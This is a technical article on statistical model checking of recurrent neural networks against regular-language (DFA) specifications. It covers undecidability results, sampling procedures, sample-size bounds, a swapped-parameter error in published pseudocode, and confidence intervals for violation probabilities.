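# Statistical model checking of recurrent neural networks against regular-language specifications

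## The question: does the network accept only permitted words?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each item to the next, so its final output can depend on the whole sequence. Engineers use RNNs for speech recognition, machine translation, time-series prediction and the control of physical systems. Many RNNs only sort sequences into two classes, for example according to whether a film review is favourable or whether a record of network traffic looks like an attack.

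One can often write down a rule that such a network must never break. Statistical model checking (SMC) uses random sampling to check whether the network ever breaks it. A tester runs the network on many random sequences and compares each verdict with the rule. A single violation shows that the network breaks the rule. If none turns up, elementary probability theory bounds how often violations can occur. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, describe this test for rules in the form of finite automata. They treat it as a simple baseline for their own method, which learns an automaton from the network and first appeared in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020).

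### Words, automata and networks

An alphabet Σ is a finite, non-empty set of letters, and a word is a finite sequence of letters from Σ. The empty word has length zero. Σ* is the infinite set of all words over Σ. A language is any set of these words, and its complement is the set of all other words in Σ*.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states Q, an initial state q₀, a transition function δ that gives one next state for each state and letter, and a set F of final states. It starts in q₀, reads a word letter by letter, following δ, and accepts the word if it ends in a state in F. The languages that DFAs accept are the regular languages. A DFA's only record of the letters it has read is its current state, and it has finitely many states, so it cannot count without limit. DFAs can still express many kinds of rules, because regular expressions and formulas of linear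 temporal logic over finite words (a notation for statements such as "every request is eventually followed by a reply") can both be compiled into DFAs.

An RNN that accepts or rejects words has four parts as well:

- a state dimension k, so that states are vectors in ℝᵏ;
- an initial state h₀ in ℝᵏ;
- a transition function f, which takes a state and a letter to the next state;
- an accept/reject function g, which takes a state to 1 or 0.

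The network processes a word a₁a₂…aₙ by computing hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) for i = 1, …, n, and accepts the word if g(hₙ) = 1. Its language L(R) is the set of words it accepts. In the simplest architecture, f multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, adds a vector that depends on the letter, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU(x) = max(0, x) to each component. The popular LSTM and GRU architectures use a more elaborate f in the same scheme.

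Under this definition, an RNN is a DFA whose finite set of states Q is replaced by ℝᵏ. Khmelnitsky and colleagues note that this assumes a finite set of input symbols and a yes-or-no answer. A network with several output classes fits only if one tests a single class against all the rest.

### Inclusion, and why not equality

Let A be a DFA, the specification, whose language contains every word that the network R is allowed to accept. The question is then whether

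L(R) ⊆ L(A).

A forbidden word is one that A rejects, and a counterexample is a forbidden word that R accepts. The property holds if there is no counterexample. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) expresses this condition by requiring the intersection of L(R) and the complement of L(A) to be empty.

The property to check is inclusion, L(R) ⊆ L(A). Equality, L(R) = L(A), is the right requirement when A completely describes what the network should accept, but it would require L(R) to be regular, which Khmelnitsky and colleagues think may rarely be the case in practice. Whoever writes the specification would also have to decide whether each word is permitted, when often only a few firm prohibitions are available.

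One example is a network that is supposed to recognise valid XML documents, where the letters are opening and closing tags from a fixed list. Valid XML nests its tags properly, to any depth, and no DFA can track unlimited nesting, so no DFA accepts exactly the valid documents. A DFA can still check a consequence of validity, that every opening tag is eventually followed by a closing tag of the same name. It needs one bit of memory per tag name, so two tag names require four states. An opening tag sets the bit, a closing tag clears it, and the DFA accepts if every bit is clear at the end. The word `<book><author></author><author></book>` is forbidden because nothing closes the second `<author>`. The word `<book><author><author></author></book>` is permitted because the one `</author>` follows both opening tags, although the word is not valid XML. A network could therefore satisfy this specification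 and still accept many invalid documents.

A network that rejects every word also satisfies inclusion, so catching wrong rejections requires the opposite check. Suppose B is a DFA for words that the network must accept, for instance all documents that consist of `<book>`, any number of `<author></author>` pairs, and `</book>`. The requirement is now L(B) ⊆ L(R), with the network on the right of the inclusion. Taking complements moves it back to the left. Swapping the final and non-final states of B gives a DFA B′ for the complement of L(B), and inverting the network's output gives a network R′ with R′(w) = 1 − R(w). Then L(B) ⊆ L(R) holds exactly when L(R′) ⊆ L(B′) holds. A counterexample to this second inclusion is a word that R′ accepts and B′ rejects, which means that R rejects it and B accepts it. The same test program therefore finds wrongly rejected words unchanged.

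Khmelnitsky and colleagues use this form for adversarial robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change whether the network accepts it. They start with a regular set of words that the network accepts, and B accepts every word within a fixed distance of that set. The enlarged set is also regular under both the Hamming distance (the number of positions at which two words of equal length differ) and the Levenshtein distance (the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into the other).

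### Why an exact answer is generally out of reach

If R were a DFA, the inclusion would be easy to decide. We could combine R and A into a single machine whose states are pairs, then search for a reachable pair in which R accepts and A rejects. If R had n states and A had m, the search would visit at most nm pairs. But when R is an RNN, its state is a vector in ℝᵏ, and the search may not terminate.

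A better search algorithm would not help in general, because RNNs with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Siegelmann and Sontag proved this in 1995. Their construction stores a stack of bits in a single neuron, as the digits of a base-4 fraction. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes how small neural circuits read the top of the stack, push a bit onto it or take one off. Two stacks and a finite control are enough for a Turing machine. According to *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017), 886 hidden units are enough to simulate one machine step per time step.

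The theorem assumes that the network stores rational numbers exactly, with as many digits as the computation needs. It also assumes that the network first reads the whole input and then keeps computing for as long as the Turing machine runs before producing its output.

An RNN as defined above gives its output immediately after reading the last letter. Chen and colleagues studied networks with this restriction, ReLU activations and rational weights. Their networks are language models, which give each word a weight between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. Even with this restriction, it is undecidable whether two such networks give every word the same weight, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every pair of networks.

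*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent network is equivalent to a probabilistic automaton. The proof uses an alphabet with the single letter a, and a one-state automaton that gives the word of n a's the weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. It then constructs a network that simulates a Turing machine, one step per letter, and gives the same weights as the automaton for as long as a "halting neuron" stays at zero. The network and the automaton are equivalent exactly if the machine never halts, and whether a Turing machine halts is undecidable. The paper also shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a network's cut-point language, the set of words with a weight of at least some threshold c, has a word in common with the language of a DFA. If the DFA accepts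 the forbidden words, this is nearly the question of this section.

The same construction proves the result directly for networks that simply accept or reject. Let h₀ contain the Turing machine's input, let f perform one machine step per letter, regardless of the letter, and let g accept when the halting neuron is 1. This network R accepts some word if and only if the machine halts. If A is the DFA that rejects every word, then L(R) ⊆ L(A) holds exactly when the machine never halts. A general procedure for deciding this inclusion would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. The lack of thinking time does not matter, because words can be arbitrarily long and each letter lets the machine take another step.

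Undecidability matters less for the networks people actually train than the word suggests. Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits, so each network has finitely many states and is, strictly, a DFA. The side-by-side search would therefore end, but not soon, because 50 state components of 32 bits each allow up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states.

The general problem is also hard when the length of the words is bounded. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that deciding whether a ReLU network and a probabilistic automaton agree on all words up to length m is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) contains the same theorem. The hardness comes from writing m in binary, which lets a short problem statement cover very long words. The theorem is no obstacle for words of at most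 50 letters, but there are still too many to check one by one. A two-letter alphabet gives 2⁵¹ − 1 of them, about 2.25 × 10¹⁵.

With finite precision, it is still NP-hard to approximate the largest difference between the weights that a network and a probabilistic automaton give to words of bounded length, even when the network needs only two bits per number. However, the network in that proof has no working memory, and the hardness comes entirely from the probabilistic automaton, so extending the result to DFA specifications would require a new argument. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether equivalence remains undecidable for sigmoid and hyperbolic-tangent activations.

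### What verifiers with access to the weights can do

None of these theorems rules out a proof about a particular network. White-box verifiers try to produce such proofs from the network's weights. The oldest general approach, unrolling, copies the RNN once for each time step, up to a bound T_max, and passes the resulting feed-forward network (one without memory) to an existing verifier. For an RNN with n memory units, a property over t steps adds (t − 1)·n nodes, and the verifier's running time can grow exponentially with the network's size.

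Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid the copies of the network that unrolling creates. They replace each memory unit with an ordinary input and keep its value between two bounds that grow linearly with time, after proving by induction that the real memory never leaves those bounds. This adds one neuron to the network, whatever the maximum number of time steps, T_max. On a small speaker-recognition network with T_max = 180, their tool finished in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. On six networks of about 220 neurons, with at most 20 time steps, it proved robustness in 1,919 of 2,850 cases (67%). The other 931 were inconclusive. The bounds may have been too loose, or the network may have been vulnerable.

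Later work has expanded the range of properties that can be checked more than the size of the networks. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, check temporal-logic properties of sequences up to a chosen length by pushing polyhedra through the layers. The number of corners multiplies, so they have to enclose the polyhedra in simpler ones. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, study networks that act in an environment over time. They prove that for piecewise-linear systems, time-bounded properties are decidable and unbounded ones are not in general. Their methods can still settle some unbounded cases, and were up to ten times faster than earlier tools on bounded properties. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*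 (2025) reports that exact reachability analysis, which computes every output that a set of inputs can produce, still works only for small networks. Work on reachability analysis continues, as in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026).

For a DFA specification over words of any length, these tools are at best a partial substitute. They need the network's weights, whereas a random test only requires running the network. Most also need a piecewise-linear network or a time bound. The tools typically analyze regions of real-valued inputs, such as all recordings close to a given one, rather than sequences of symbols.

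### Where the randomness comes from

Model checking originally meant automatically and exhaustively comparing a system with a specification. Statistical model checking began as a substitute for exhaustive checking in systems that behave randomly, such as a protocol that sends messages over an unreliable channel. Such a system may behave differently each time it runs, so the method estimates the probability that a run violates the specification. It simulates many runs, counts the violations, and puts a statistical bound on the error of the estimate.

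The same method applies when the system includes a neural network. In *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, a network chooses actions whose outcomes are affected by noise. Once the network has fixed the choices, the system is a Markov chain, which moves from state to state with fixed probabilities, and sampling its runs gives an estimate of the safety risk.

An RNN that classifies words, by contrast, is deterministic, so it classifies a given word the same way every time. Its counterexamples form a fixed set, L(R) minus L(A). The test is random only because the tester draws words from a probability distribution P (in the procedure of Khmelnitsky and colleagues, by adding random letters until a random stop). The violation probability μ is the probability that a word drawn from P is a counterexample. It depends on the network, the specification and P, so two testers using different distributions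 can correctly obtain different values of μ for the same network.

### A small example with a known answer

One example is a specification A over the alphabet {a, b} that rejects exactly the words that begin with ten b's. Its DFA has 12 states. Ten of them count the opening b's, from zero to nine. In these states, each b raises the count by one until the tenth leads to the state "violated", while an a leads to the state "safe". Once A enters "safe" or "violated", it stays there. Every state except "violated" is final, so a word shorter than ten letters is always permitted.

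The network R is faulty because it accepts every word. In the notation above, one can set k = 1 and h₀ = 0, let f return 0 for every state and letter, and let g return 1. The fault would be obvious to anyone who could look inside the network, but the tester sees only verdicts, and nearly all of them are correct. Of the 2,047 words with at most ten letters, only the word of ten b's is a counterexample. Among words of any fixed length from ten upwards, one in 1,024 is a counterexample, because the first ten letters must all be b and the rest are free. The set of counterexamples is still infinite, and how often a random test finds one depends on how often it draws words of ten letters or more.

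## The test procedure, step by step

The tester starts with a network R, a specification A, an error tolerance ε and a failure probability γ. The tolerance ε is the violation probability that the tester is willing to accept, and γ is the allowed chance of passing a network whose violation probability is ε or more. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the 2021 conference version of their work, set out the procedure in six lines of pseudocode. In words, the tester does this:

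1. Compute n, the number of words to test, from ε and γ.
2. Draw a random word w.
3. Run A and R on w.
4. If A rejects w and R accepts it, stop and report "Counterexample w".
5. Otherwise go back to step 2. After n words without a counterexample, report "Property satisfied".

The loop uses only the network's verdicts, so a tester can apply it to a network on someone else's server, as long as the server returns a verdict for every word. The preprint, *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, defines a network by its state vector and transition function, and the journal version by Khmelnitsky and colleagues defines it as a function that maps each word to 0 or 1, but the test is the same under both definitions.

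### Drawing a word

Σ* is infinite, so no generator can give every word the same probability. Khmelnitsky and colleagues build each word letter by letter. Before each letter, the generator stops with probability p. If it goes on, it picks the letter a with probability p_a, and by default all letters are equally likely. A word w = a₁a₂…aₘ therefore has the probability

P(w) = p_{a₁} · p_{a₂} · … · p_{aₘ} · (1 − p)ᵐ · p.

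The factor (1 − p)ᵐ is the probability that the generator continues m times, and the final factor p is the probability that it then stops. The letter probabilities sum to 1, so the total probability of all words of length m is (1 − p)ᵐp. Word length therefore has a geometric distribution, with mean 1/p − 1 and variance (1 − p)/p². The stopping probability p can be any number above 0 and up to 1. At p = 1 the generator produces only the empty word.

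With p = 0.1, for example, word length has a mean of nine letters and a standard deviation of about 9.5. One draw in ten gives the empty word, and about 35% give words of ten letters or more (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349).

The generator draws each word independently, so the same word can appear more than once. Each repeat has to count as a separate draw because the statistical bound assumes n independent words from P. Discarding repeats and drawing replacements would change the distribution being sampled. The tester can still store the network's classification of a word and reuse it when the word reappears.

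### The violation probability

The violation probability adds up the probabilities of all counterexamples:

μ = P(L(R) \ L(A)) = Σ P(w), over all words w that R accepts and A rejects.

The network R is ε-approximately correct with respect to the specification A if μ < ε, where μ is the probability that the generator produces a word that R wrongly accepts. Words that R wrongly rejects do not count toward μ.

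In the running example, A forbids the words that begin with ten b's and R accepts everything. The generator produces such a word exactly when, ten times in a row, it goes on and then picks b. With p = 0.1 and equally likely letters, this has the probability

μ = (0.9 × 0.5)¹⁰ = 0.45¹⁰ ≈ 0.00034,

or about one word in 2,940. Whether the network is approximately correct now depends on the tolerance. It is at ε = 0.001 and it is not at ε = 0.0001. In their experiments on randomly generated automata, Khmelnitsky and colleagues set ε to 0.0005. By that standard, and with this generator, a network that accepts every word would count as approximately correct for this specification.

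If p lies strictly between 0 and 1 and every letter has a positive probability, then every word has a positive probability, so μ = 0 exactly when L(R) ⊆ L(A). The test can only give statistical evidence that μ is below some positive ε, and cannot establish that μ = 0.

### Four draws by hand

Suppose the generator, again with p = 0.1, produces these four words for the running example. The second column gives the probability of drawing each word.

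| Word | P(w) | Where A ends | Verdict of A | Verdict of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abb | 0.0091 | "safe" | accepts | accepts |
| the empty word | 0.1 | count 0 | accepts | accepts |
| bbbbbb | 0.00083 | count 6 | accepts | accepts |
| bbbbbbbbbbab | 0.0000069 | "violated" | rejects | accepts |

On abb, the first letter takes A to "safe", where it stays for the other two letters. The second word is empty, so A stays in its initial state, which is final. On the third word, A's count of b's reaches six, below the ten required for rejection, so A accepts. The loop continues after each of these words.

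On the fourth word, the tenth b moves A to "violated", and the last two letters cannot move it out. The network's state stays at 0 through all twelve letters, and its output is 1. The tester reports the counterexample and stops without testing the rest of the n words.

A real test would rarely find a counterexample so soon. Without a limit on the number of words, the tester would need to draw 1/μ words on average, about 2,940, to find the first one.

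### A certain answer and a statistical one

A reported counterexample w is certain, which makes it the stronger of the two possible reports. Anyone who has the network and the automaton can check it by running both on w once, without knowing how the tester found the word or which distribution it came from. The tester can also look for a simpler counterexample by deleting letters from w and running both machines again. In the example, the word is still a counterexample without the final ab.

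This means that every reported word really violates A, so there are no false alarms. Extracting an automaton from the network and model checking that automaton gives no such assurance. Khmelnitsky and colleagues point out that a violation found this way may come from an error in the extracted automaton, not from the network. One still has to run the network on the word to find out.

Even a confirmed counterexample shows only a conflict between R and A. If the specification omits a legitimate case, the network may be right and the automaton wrong. The second run also has to reproduce the first. A network that accepts when a computed score exceeds 0.5 could give a different result for a borderline word on a machine that rounds differently, so the tester should record the software and hardware along with the word.

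"Property satisfied" means only that the tester found no counterexample among the n words it sampled. The faulty network in the example would pass a test of 1,000 words about 71% of the time, since that is the chance that none of 1,000 independent draws begins with ten b's. Testing more words reduces this chance but never brings it to zero. Khmelnitsky and colleagues therefore prove only that a network that passes the procedure is ε-approximately correct "with probability at least 1 − γ".

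### What a test costs

An RNN computes one new state per letter, so running it on a word of m letters takes m network steps and one evaluation of the output function g. If no counterexample turns up and the tester runs the network on every word, the expected total is

n · (1/p − 1) network steps.

For n = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the expected total is 9,000 steps. Individual word lengths vary widely, but the variations largely cancel. The total has a variance of 1,000 × 90 = 90,000 and a standard deviation of 300 steps.

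A network step takes far more computation than a step of the DFA, which only looks up the next state in a table. In the simplest architecture, multiplying the state by the k × k matrix takes k² multiplications. The largest networks that Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained on random automata had a hidden dimension of 600, so one such matrix requires 360,000 multiplications per letter. Their networks were LSTMs with up to four layers, and each layer needs several matrices.

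The published pseudocode only asks whether w lies in L(R) \ L(A), and leaves open which machine runs first. The DFA should. If A accepts the word, it cannot be a counterexample whatever the network does, so the tester can skip the network and draw the next word. The expected number of network runs then falls from n to

n · P(forbidden words).

The result of the test does not change, because the tester skips only runs that could not have affected it.

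How much this saves depends on the specification. In the running example, only one word in about 2,940 is forbidden, so a test of 1,000 words would usually finish without running the network at all. Such a test examines little, because any network would pass if the generator produced no forbidden word.

Running the DFA first helps less for the XML specification with two tag names. Suppose the generator picks each of the four tags with equal probability and again stops with probability 0.1. Whether a word is forbidden depends only on the last tag of each name, and a word is forbidden with probability about 0.63, so running the DFA first avoids only about 37% of the network runs. The saving in network steps is even smaller, because long words are more likely to leave a tag open, and the forbidden words that the network must still read contain about 74% of all the letters.

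### The same scheme in older model checking

Neural networks were not the first use of searches that draw samples, stop at the first violation and otherwise give a statistical answer. In *Monte Carlo Methods for Process Algebra*, Grosu and Smolka (2005) review MC², an algorithm of this kind that they had introduced in *Monte Carlo Model Checking*. MC² checks whether a finite-state system satisfies a formula of linear temporal logic. Because these systems run forever, it uses Büchi automata, which read infinite words and accept if they pass through a final state infinitely often. It combines the system with an automaton for the negated formula, so every word the combined automaton accepts is a violation.

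MC² samples "lassos", which are paths that lead into a cycle. It starts a random walk in an initial state of the combined automaton, picks each next transition uniformly at random, and stops when a state repeats. If the cycle contains a final state, the system can go round it forever and violate the formula, so the lasso is a counterexample. Otherwise the algorithm tries again, up to a number of times that it computes from an error margin and a confidence parameter. Grosu and Smolka give the example of a small automaton with four lassos, which have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Only one of the two rarest is a counterexample, so each sample has a 1/8 chance of finding one. This probability corresponds to μ in the test of an RNN.

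Grosu and Smolka also use the algorithm to check whether every behaviour of an implementation is a behaviour of its specification, which is again a question of language inclusion. Their random walk follows the system's transitions, so every sample is a behaviour of the system, and a walk in a finite system must eventually repeat a state. But the state vector of an RNN as defined here may never repeat, so the generator needs a stopping probability to end each word. The generator also draws words without regard to whether the network accepts them.

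### An earlier Monte Carlo study of RNNs

*Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques* (Vengertsev and Sherman, 2020) examined how well random sampling works for checking RNNs, some months before the preprint by Khmelnitsky and colleagues. Vengertsev and Sherman model the network as a set of states with labelled transitions between them (a labelled transition system) and express its requirements in linear temporal logic. Their two test networks read text and predict the next character.

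Vengertsev and Sherman define six properties. Four (high confidence, decisiveness, robustness and coverage) concern single states. The other two are temporal and concern a computation over several states. A DFA specification, by contrast, constrains only the final verdict on each word, not the network's confidence while reading it.

The study estimates how often each property holds, whereas the inclusion test looks for a single violation and can stop as soon as it finds one. Vengertsev and Sherman concluded that neither network satisfied the properties often enough to count as safe. Both did better on the state properties than on the temporal ones.

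To judge the sampling itself, Vengertsev and Sherman compared its estimates with those from exploring the models exhaustively. Sampling usually needed only a small fraction of the model for state properties, but they report that it had to analyse up to 20% of the computations for temporal properties.

That percentage does not carry over to larger networks or longer words. Calculating it required knowing the total number of computations, and so required models small enough to explore completely. The number of independent samples sufficient for a given statistical precision does not grow with the number of possible computations, so the same sample would be a smaller share of a larger model's computations. If a tester did need 20% of all words of at most 50 letters over a two-letter alphabet, that would be about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ words, and sampling would be as infeasible as checking them all.

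## How many words are enough

The first step of the procedure computes n, the number of words to test, from the error tolerance ε and the failure probability γ. In the conference version, Khmelnitsky and colleagues use

n = ln(2/γ)/(2ε²).

The main experiments set both ε and γ to 0.0005, for which the formula gives about 16.6 million words. About 15,200 words are enough for the same guarantee. The larger number comes from a theorem about estimating a probability to within ε, which is harder than what the test does.

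### The published bound

Suppose the tester draws n words and m of them are counterexamples. Each draw is a counterexample with probability μ, independently of the others, so m has a binomial distribution and the fraction m/n has the expected value μ. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this fraction ends up far above μ:

P(m/n − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

The left side is the chance, over the random choice of all n words, that the observed fraction exceeds the true probability by ε or more. The right side shrinks exponentially as n grows. It does not contain μ, so the same bound holds for every network, specification and word distribution. Okamoto proved this special case in 1959, before Hoeffding's more general theorem. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calls it the Okamoto bound.

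The same limit applies to fractions that are too low. Adding the two chances gives

P(|m/n − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2exp(−2nε²).

The tester wants the right side to be at most γ. Dividing 2exp(−2nε²) ≤ γ by 2 and taking logarithms gives −2nε² ≤ ln(γ/2), and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/γ)/(2ε²).

With that many words, μ lies within ε of m/n with probability at least 1 − γ. The test reports "Property satisfied" only if m = 0, in which case being within ε of m/n means being below ε. Khmelnitsky and colleagues argue for their guarantee this way.

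Lowering γ raises n slowly, because γ appears only inside a logarithm. At ε = 0.001, lowering γ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises n from 1.84 million to 4.15 million. Lowering ε raises n much faster, since halving it quadruples n. Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004) chose their parameters accordingly in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, which estimates how often random systems satisfy temporal-logic formulas. They allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻¹⁰ but accepted an error of 0.01. Their formula, 4ln(2/δ)/ε² with δ for the failure probability, has a constant eight times larger than the one above. At their settings it requires 948,760 runs, although 118,595 would be enough.

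### What a clean run requires

This derivation bounds the error in both directions, but only an underestimate can make the test pass a bad network. If the observed fraction is too high, m is positive and the tester reports a counterexample. Dropping the bound on overestimates changes ln(2/γ) to ln(1/γ), which reduces the required number of words only slightly. Using the fact that the test passes only if m is exactly zero reduces it much more.

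Take a network with μ ≥ ε. A single draw misses all its counterexamples with probability 1 − μ, which is at most 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so n of them all miss with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Since 1 − x ≤ e⁻ˣ for every x,

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

The right side is at most γ as soon as

n ≥ ln(1/γ)/ε.

This is the zero-counterexample bound. The table compares it with the published number, with both rounded to the nearest whole word.

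| ε | γ | Hoeffding, ln(2/γ)/(2ε²) | Zero-counterexample, ln(1/γ)/ε | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26,492 | 461 | 57 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 1,844,440 | 2,996 | 616 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 16,588,099 | 15,202 | 1,091 |

At an average of nine letters per word, the last row means about 149 million network steps against 137,000.

Using (1 − ε)ⁿ directly, instead of e^(−εn), gives the slightly smaller number ln γ/ln(1 − ε), which *Monte Carlo Model Checking* uses for its random lassos. For the three rows, this number is 459, 2,995 and 15,199 words. No smaller number can work for a test that passes only clean runs, because a network with μ = ε passes with probability exactly (1 − ε)ⁿ. Grosu and Smolka present the calculation as a test of the hypothesis that violations have probability at least ε. The tester rejects this hypothesis after a clean run, and the chance of rejecting it wrongly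 is below the chosen limit.

A network with μ = ε produces εn counterexamples on average, and the bound sets this average to ln(1/γ), which is 3.0 for γ = 0.05 and 7.6 for γ = 0.0005. The first value gives the statistical rule of three, which is that after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence.

The guarantee that Khmelnitsky and colleagues state for the larger number of words is correct but far weaker than it could be. Suppose a network passes on all 16,588,099 words, the number used for ε = γ = 0.0005. If μ were 0.0005, the probability of this would be below 10⁻³⁶⁰⁰, but the theorem gives a bound of only 0.0005. Alternatively, the tester can keep γ at 0.0005 and conclude that μ is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁷.

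The same papers already contain a bound of the cheaper kind. Property-directed verification (PDV) and the learn-then-check method (AAMC) both learn an automaton from the network, and both use random words to compare the network with each hypothesis. For these comparisons, Khmelnitsky and colleagues take the sample size

(1/ε)·(ln(1/γ) + (k + 1)·ln 2),

where k is the number of earlier comparisons and the terms with ln 2 allow for repeated tests. The formula goes back to Dana Angluin's work on learning automata. At ε = γ = 0.0005 the first comparison takes 16,588 words, a thousandth of what the plain random test has to complete before it can pass a network, and each later comparison takes 1,386 more. The difference has no effect on runs that find a counterexample, since these stop before reaching n. It does make the plain test look slow on networks without easily found faults.

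### Why one bound grows with 1/ε² and the other with 1/ε

The fraction m/n has standard deviation √(μ(1 − μ)/n). This is largest at μ = 1/2, where it equals 1/(2√n). An estimate accurate to within ε needs a standard deviation of about ε or less, so n has to grow with 1/ε². Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about μ, so it has to cover this worst case, in which half of all drawn words are counterexamples.

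Such a network fails the random test within a few words. The hard cases are networks with μ close to ε, and for them the standard deviation is only about √(ε/n), which falls below ε once n exceeds 1/ε. With ε = 0.001 and 2,996 words, the standard deviation is 0.0006 for a network with μ = 0.001, compared with 0.0091, or nine times the tolerance, for a network with μ = 1/2.

### The exchanged parameters

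The first version of the work, *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, swaps ε and γ, giving ln(2/ε)/(2γ²) as the number of loop repetitions in both the pseudocode and the proof of its guarantee. The conference version by Khmelnitsky and colleagues corrects the formula in the pseudocode and states the theorem without a proof. Their journal version keeps the corrected pseudocode, but its proof again uses ln(2/ε)/(2γ²), so a test programmed from the proof differs from one that follows the pseudocode.

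Substituting the exchanged number into Hoeffding's bound turns 2exp(−2nε²) into

2·(ε/2)^(ε²/γ²).

This equals γ if ε = γ. The experiments always set both parameters to the same value (0.0005 in most cases, 0.01 for adversarial robustness), so the mistake cannot have changed their results.

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.05, the exchanged formula prescribes 1,521 words instead of 1,844,440. The bound on the error probability is then 1.99, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. A network with μ = 0.001 passes with probability 0.999¹⁵²¹ ≈ 0.22, more than four times the 0.05 that the tester meant to allow. The problem gets worse with a stricter tolerance of ε = 0.0001, where the formula prescribes only 1,981 words and a network with μ = 0.0001 passes about 82% of the time.

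Exchanging ε and γ does limited damage because Hoeffding's number is usually much larger than a run without counterexamples needs. At ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.01, the wrong formula gives 38,005 words, while such a run needs only 4,606. Its guarantee fails only when ε is much smaller than γ: below about 0.0022 for γ = 0.05, and below about 0.00009 for γ = 0.01. If ε is larger than γ, the tester just draws more words than necessary. At ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.001, the exchange gives 1,844,440 words, although the correct Hoeffding number is 1,521 and the zero-counterexample bound is 139.

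Halving each parameter in turn is a quick way to catch the error in a program. Halving ε should quadruple the Hoeffding number, and halving γ should barely change it.

Differences in notation make such slips easy. Budde and colleagues use γ for the confidence level, so their γ = 0.95 corresponds to γ = 0.05 here. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) uses ε for the full width of an interval, which is twice the margin of error. Entering a full width where the formula expects a margin cuts the sample size to a quarter of what it should be. Even the derivation that Budde and colleagues published in the conference proceedings had two inequalities reversed, which their extended version corrects.

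### When the tester wants to know μ

Requiring a run without counterexamples makes sense if the network is expected to have none, or almost none. The network in the running example accepts every word and has μ ≈ 0.00034, so it is approximately correct at ε = 0.0005. But 15,202 words contain 5.2 counterexamples on average, and the test finds at least one in about 99.4% of runs.

The tester needs an estimate of μ to judge whether violations are rare enough to tolerate, or whether retraining has made them rarer. A single counterexample is not enough for this, so the tester has to run the network on all n words, count the counterexamples, and compute a confidence interval that contains μ with probability at least 1 − γ.

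Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval m/n ± √(ln(2/γ)/(2n)). Its width does not depend on the number of counterexamples found, which is a serious weakness when μ is small.

The Clopper–Pearson (exact binomial) interval is computed from m, the number of counterexamples found. Its upper end is the value of μ at which the probability of m or fewer counterexamples is γ/2, and its lower end is the value at which the probability of m or more is γ/2. For m = 0, the lower end is 0 and the upper end solves (1 − μ)ⁿ = γ/2. A tester who needs only an upper limit can assign all of γ to that end, which gives (1 − μ)ⁿ = γ. The zero-counterexample bound comes from the same equation, solved for n instead of μ.

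The next table shows the results of four methods for 2,996 words at γ = 0.05, once with no counterexample and once with three. The figures come from the standard formulas, with negative lower bounds set to 0.

| Method | Interval for μ if m = 0 | Interval for μ if m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.0248 | 0 to 0.0258 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 0.0012 | 0.0002 to 0.0029 |
| Wilson with continuity correction | 0 to 0.0016 | 0.0003 to 0.0032 |
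| Wald | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.0021 |

For the same run, which found no counterexamples, Hoeffding's upper limit is about twenty times the Clopper–Pearson limit. A tester who used Hoeffding's limit would conclude that up to one word in 40 might be a counterexample.

The Wald interval, the textbook formula based on the normal distribution, errs the other way. It estimates the spread from the observed fraction, so when m = 0 it shrinks to the single point 0, which implies that the network is perfect. Suppose μ = 0.001 and the tester draws 1,000 words. No counterexample turns up in 37% of such runs, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value at most 63% of the time. Budde and colleagues call a method sound only if it reaches the stated confidence for every possible value of the probability. The Wald interval reaches it at best on average over all values, which doesn't help a tester whose μ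 is near zero.

Budde and colleagues report that the coverage of the Wilson interval with continuity correction falls slightly short at high confidence levels when the probability is close to 0 or 1, although Meggendorfer and colleagues, all three of whom are also in Budde's group, list it among the sound methods. Violation probabilities are usually close to 0, so Clopper–Pearson is the safer choice here.

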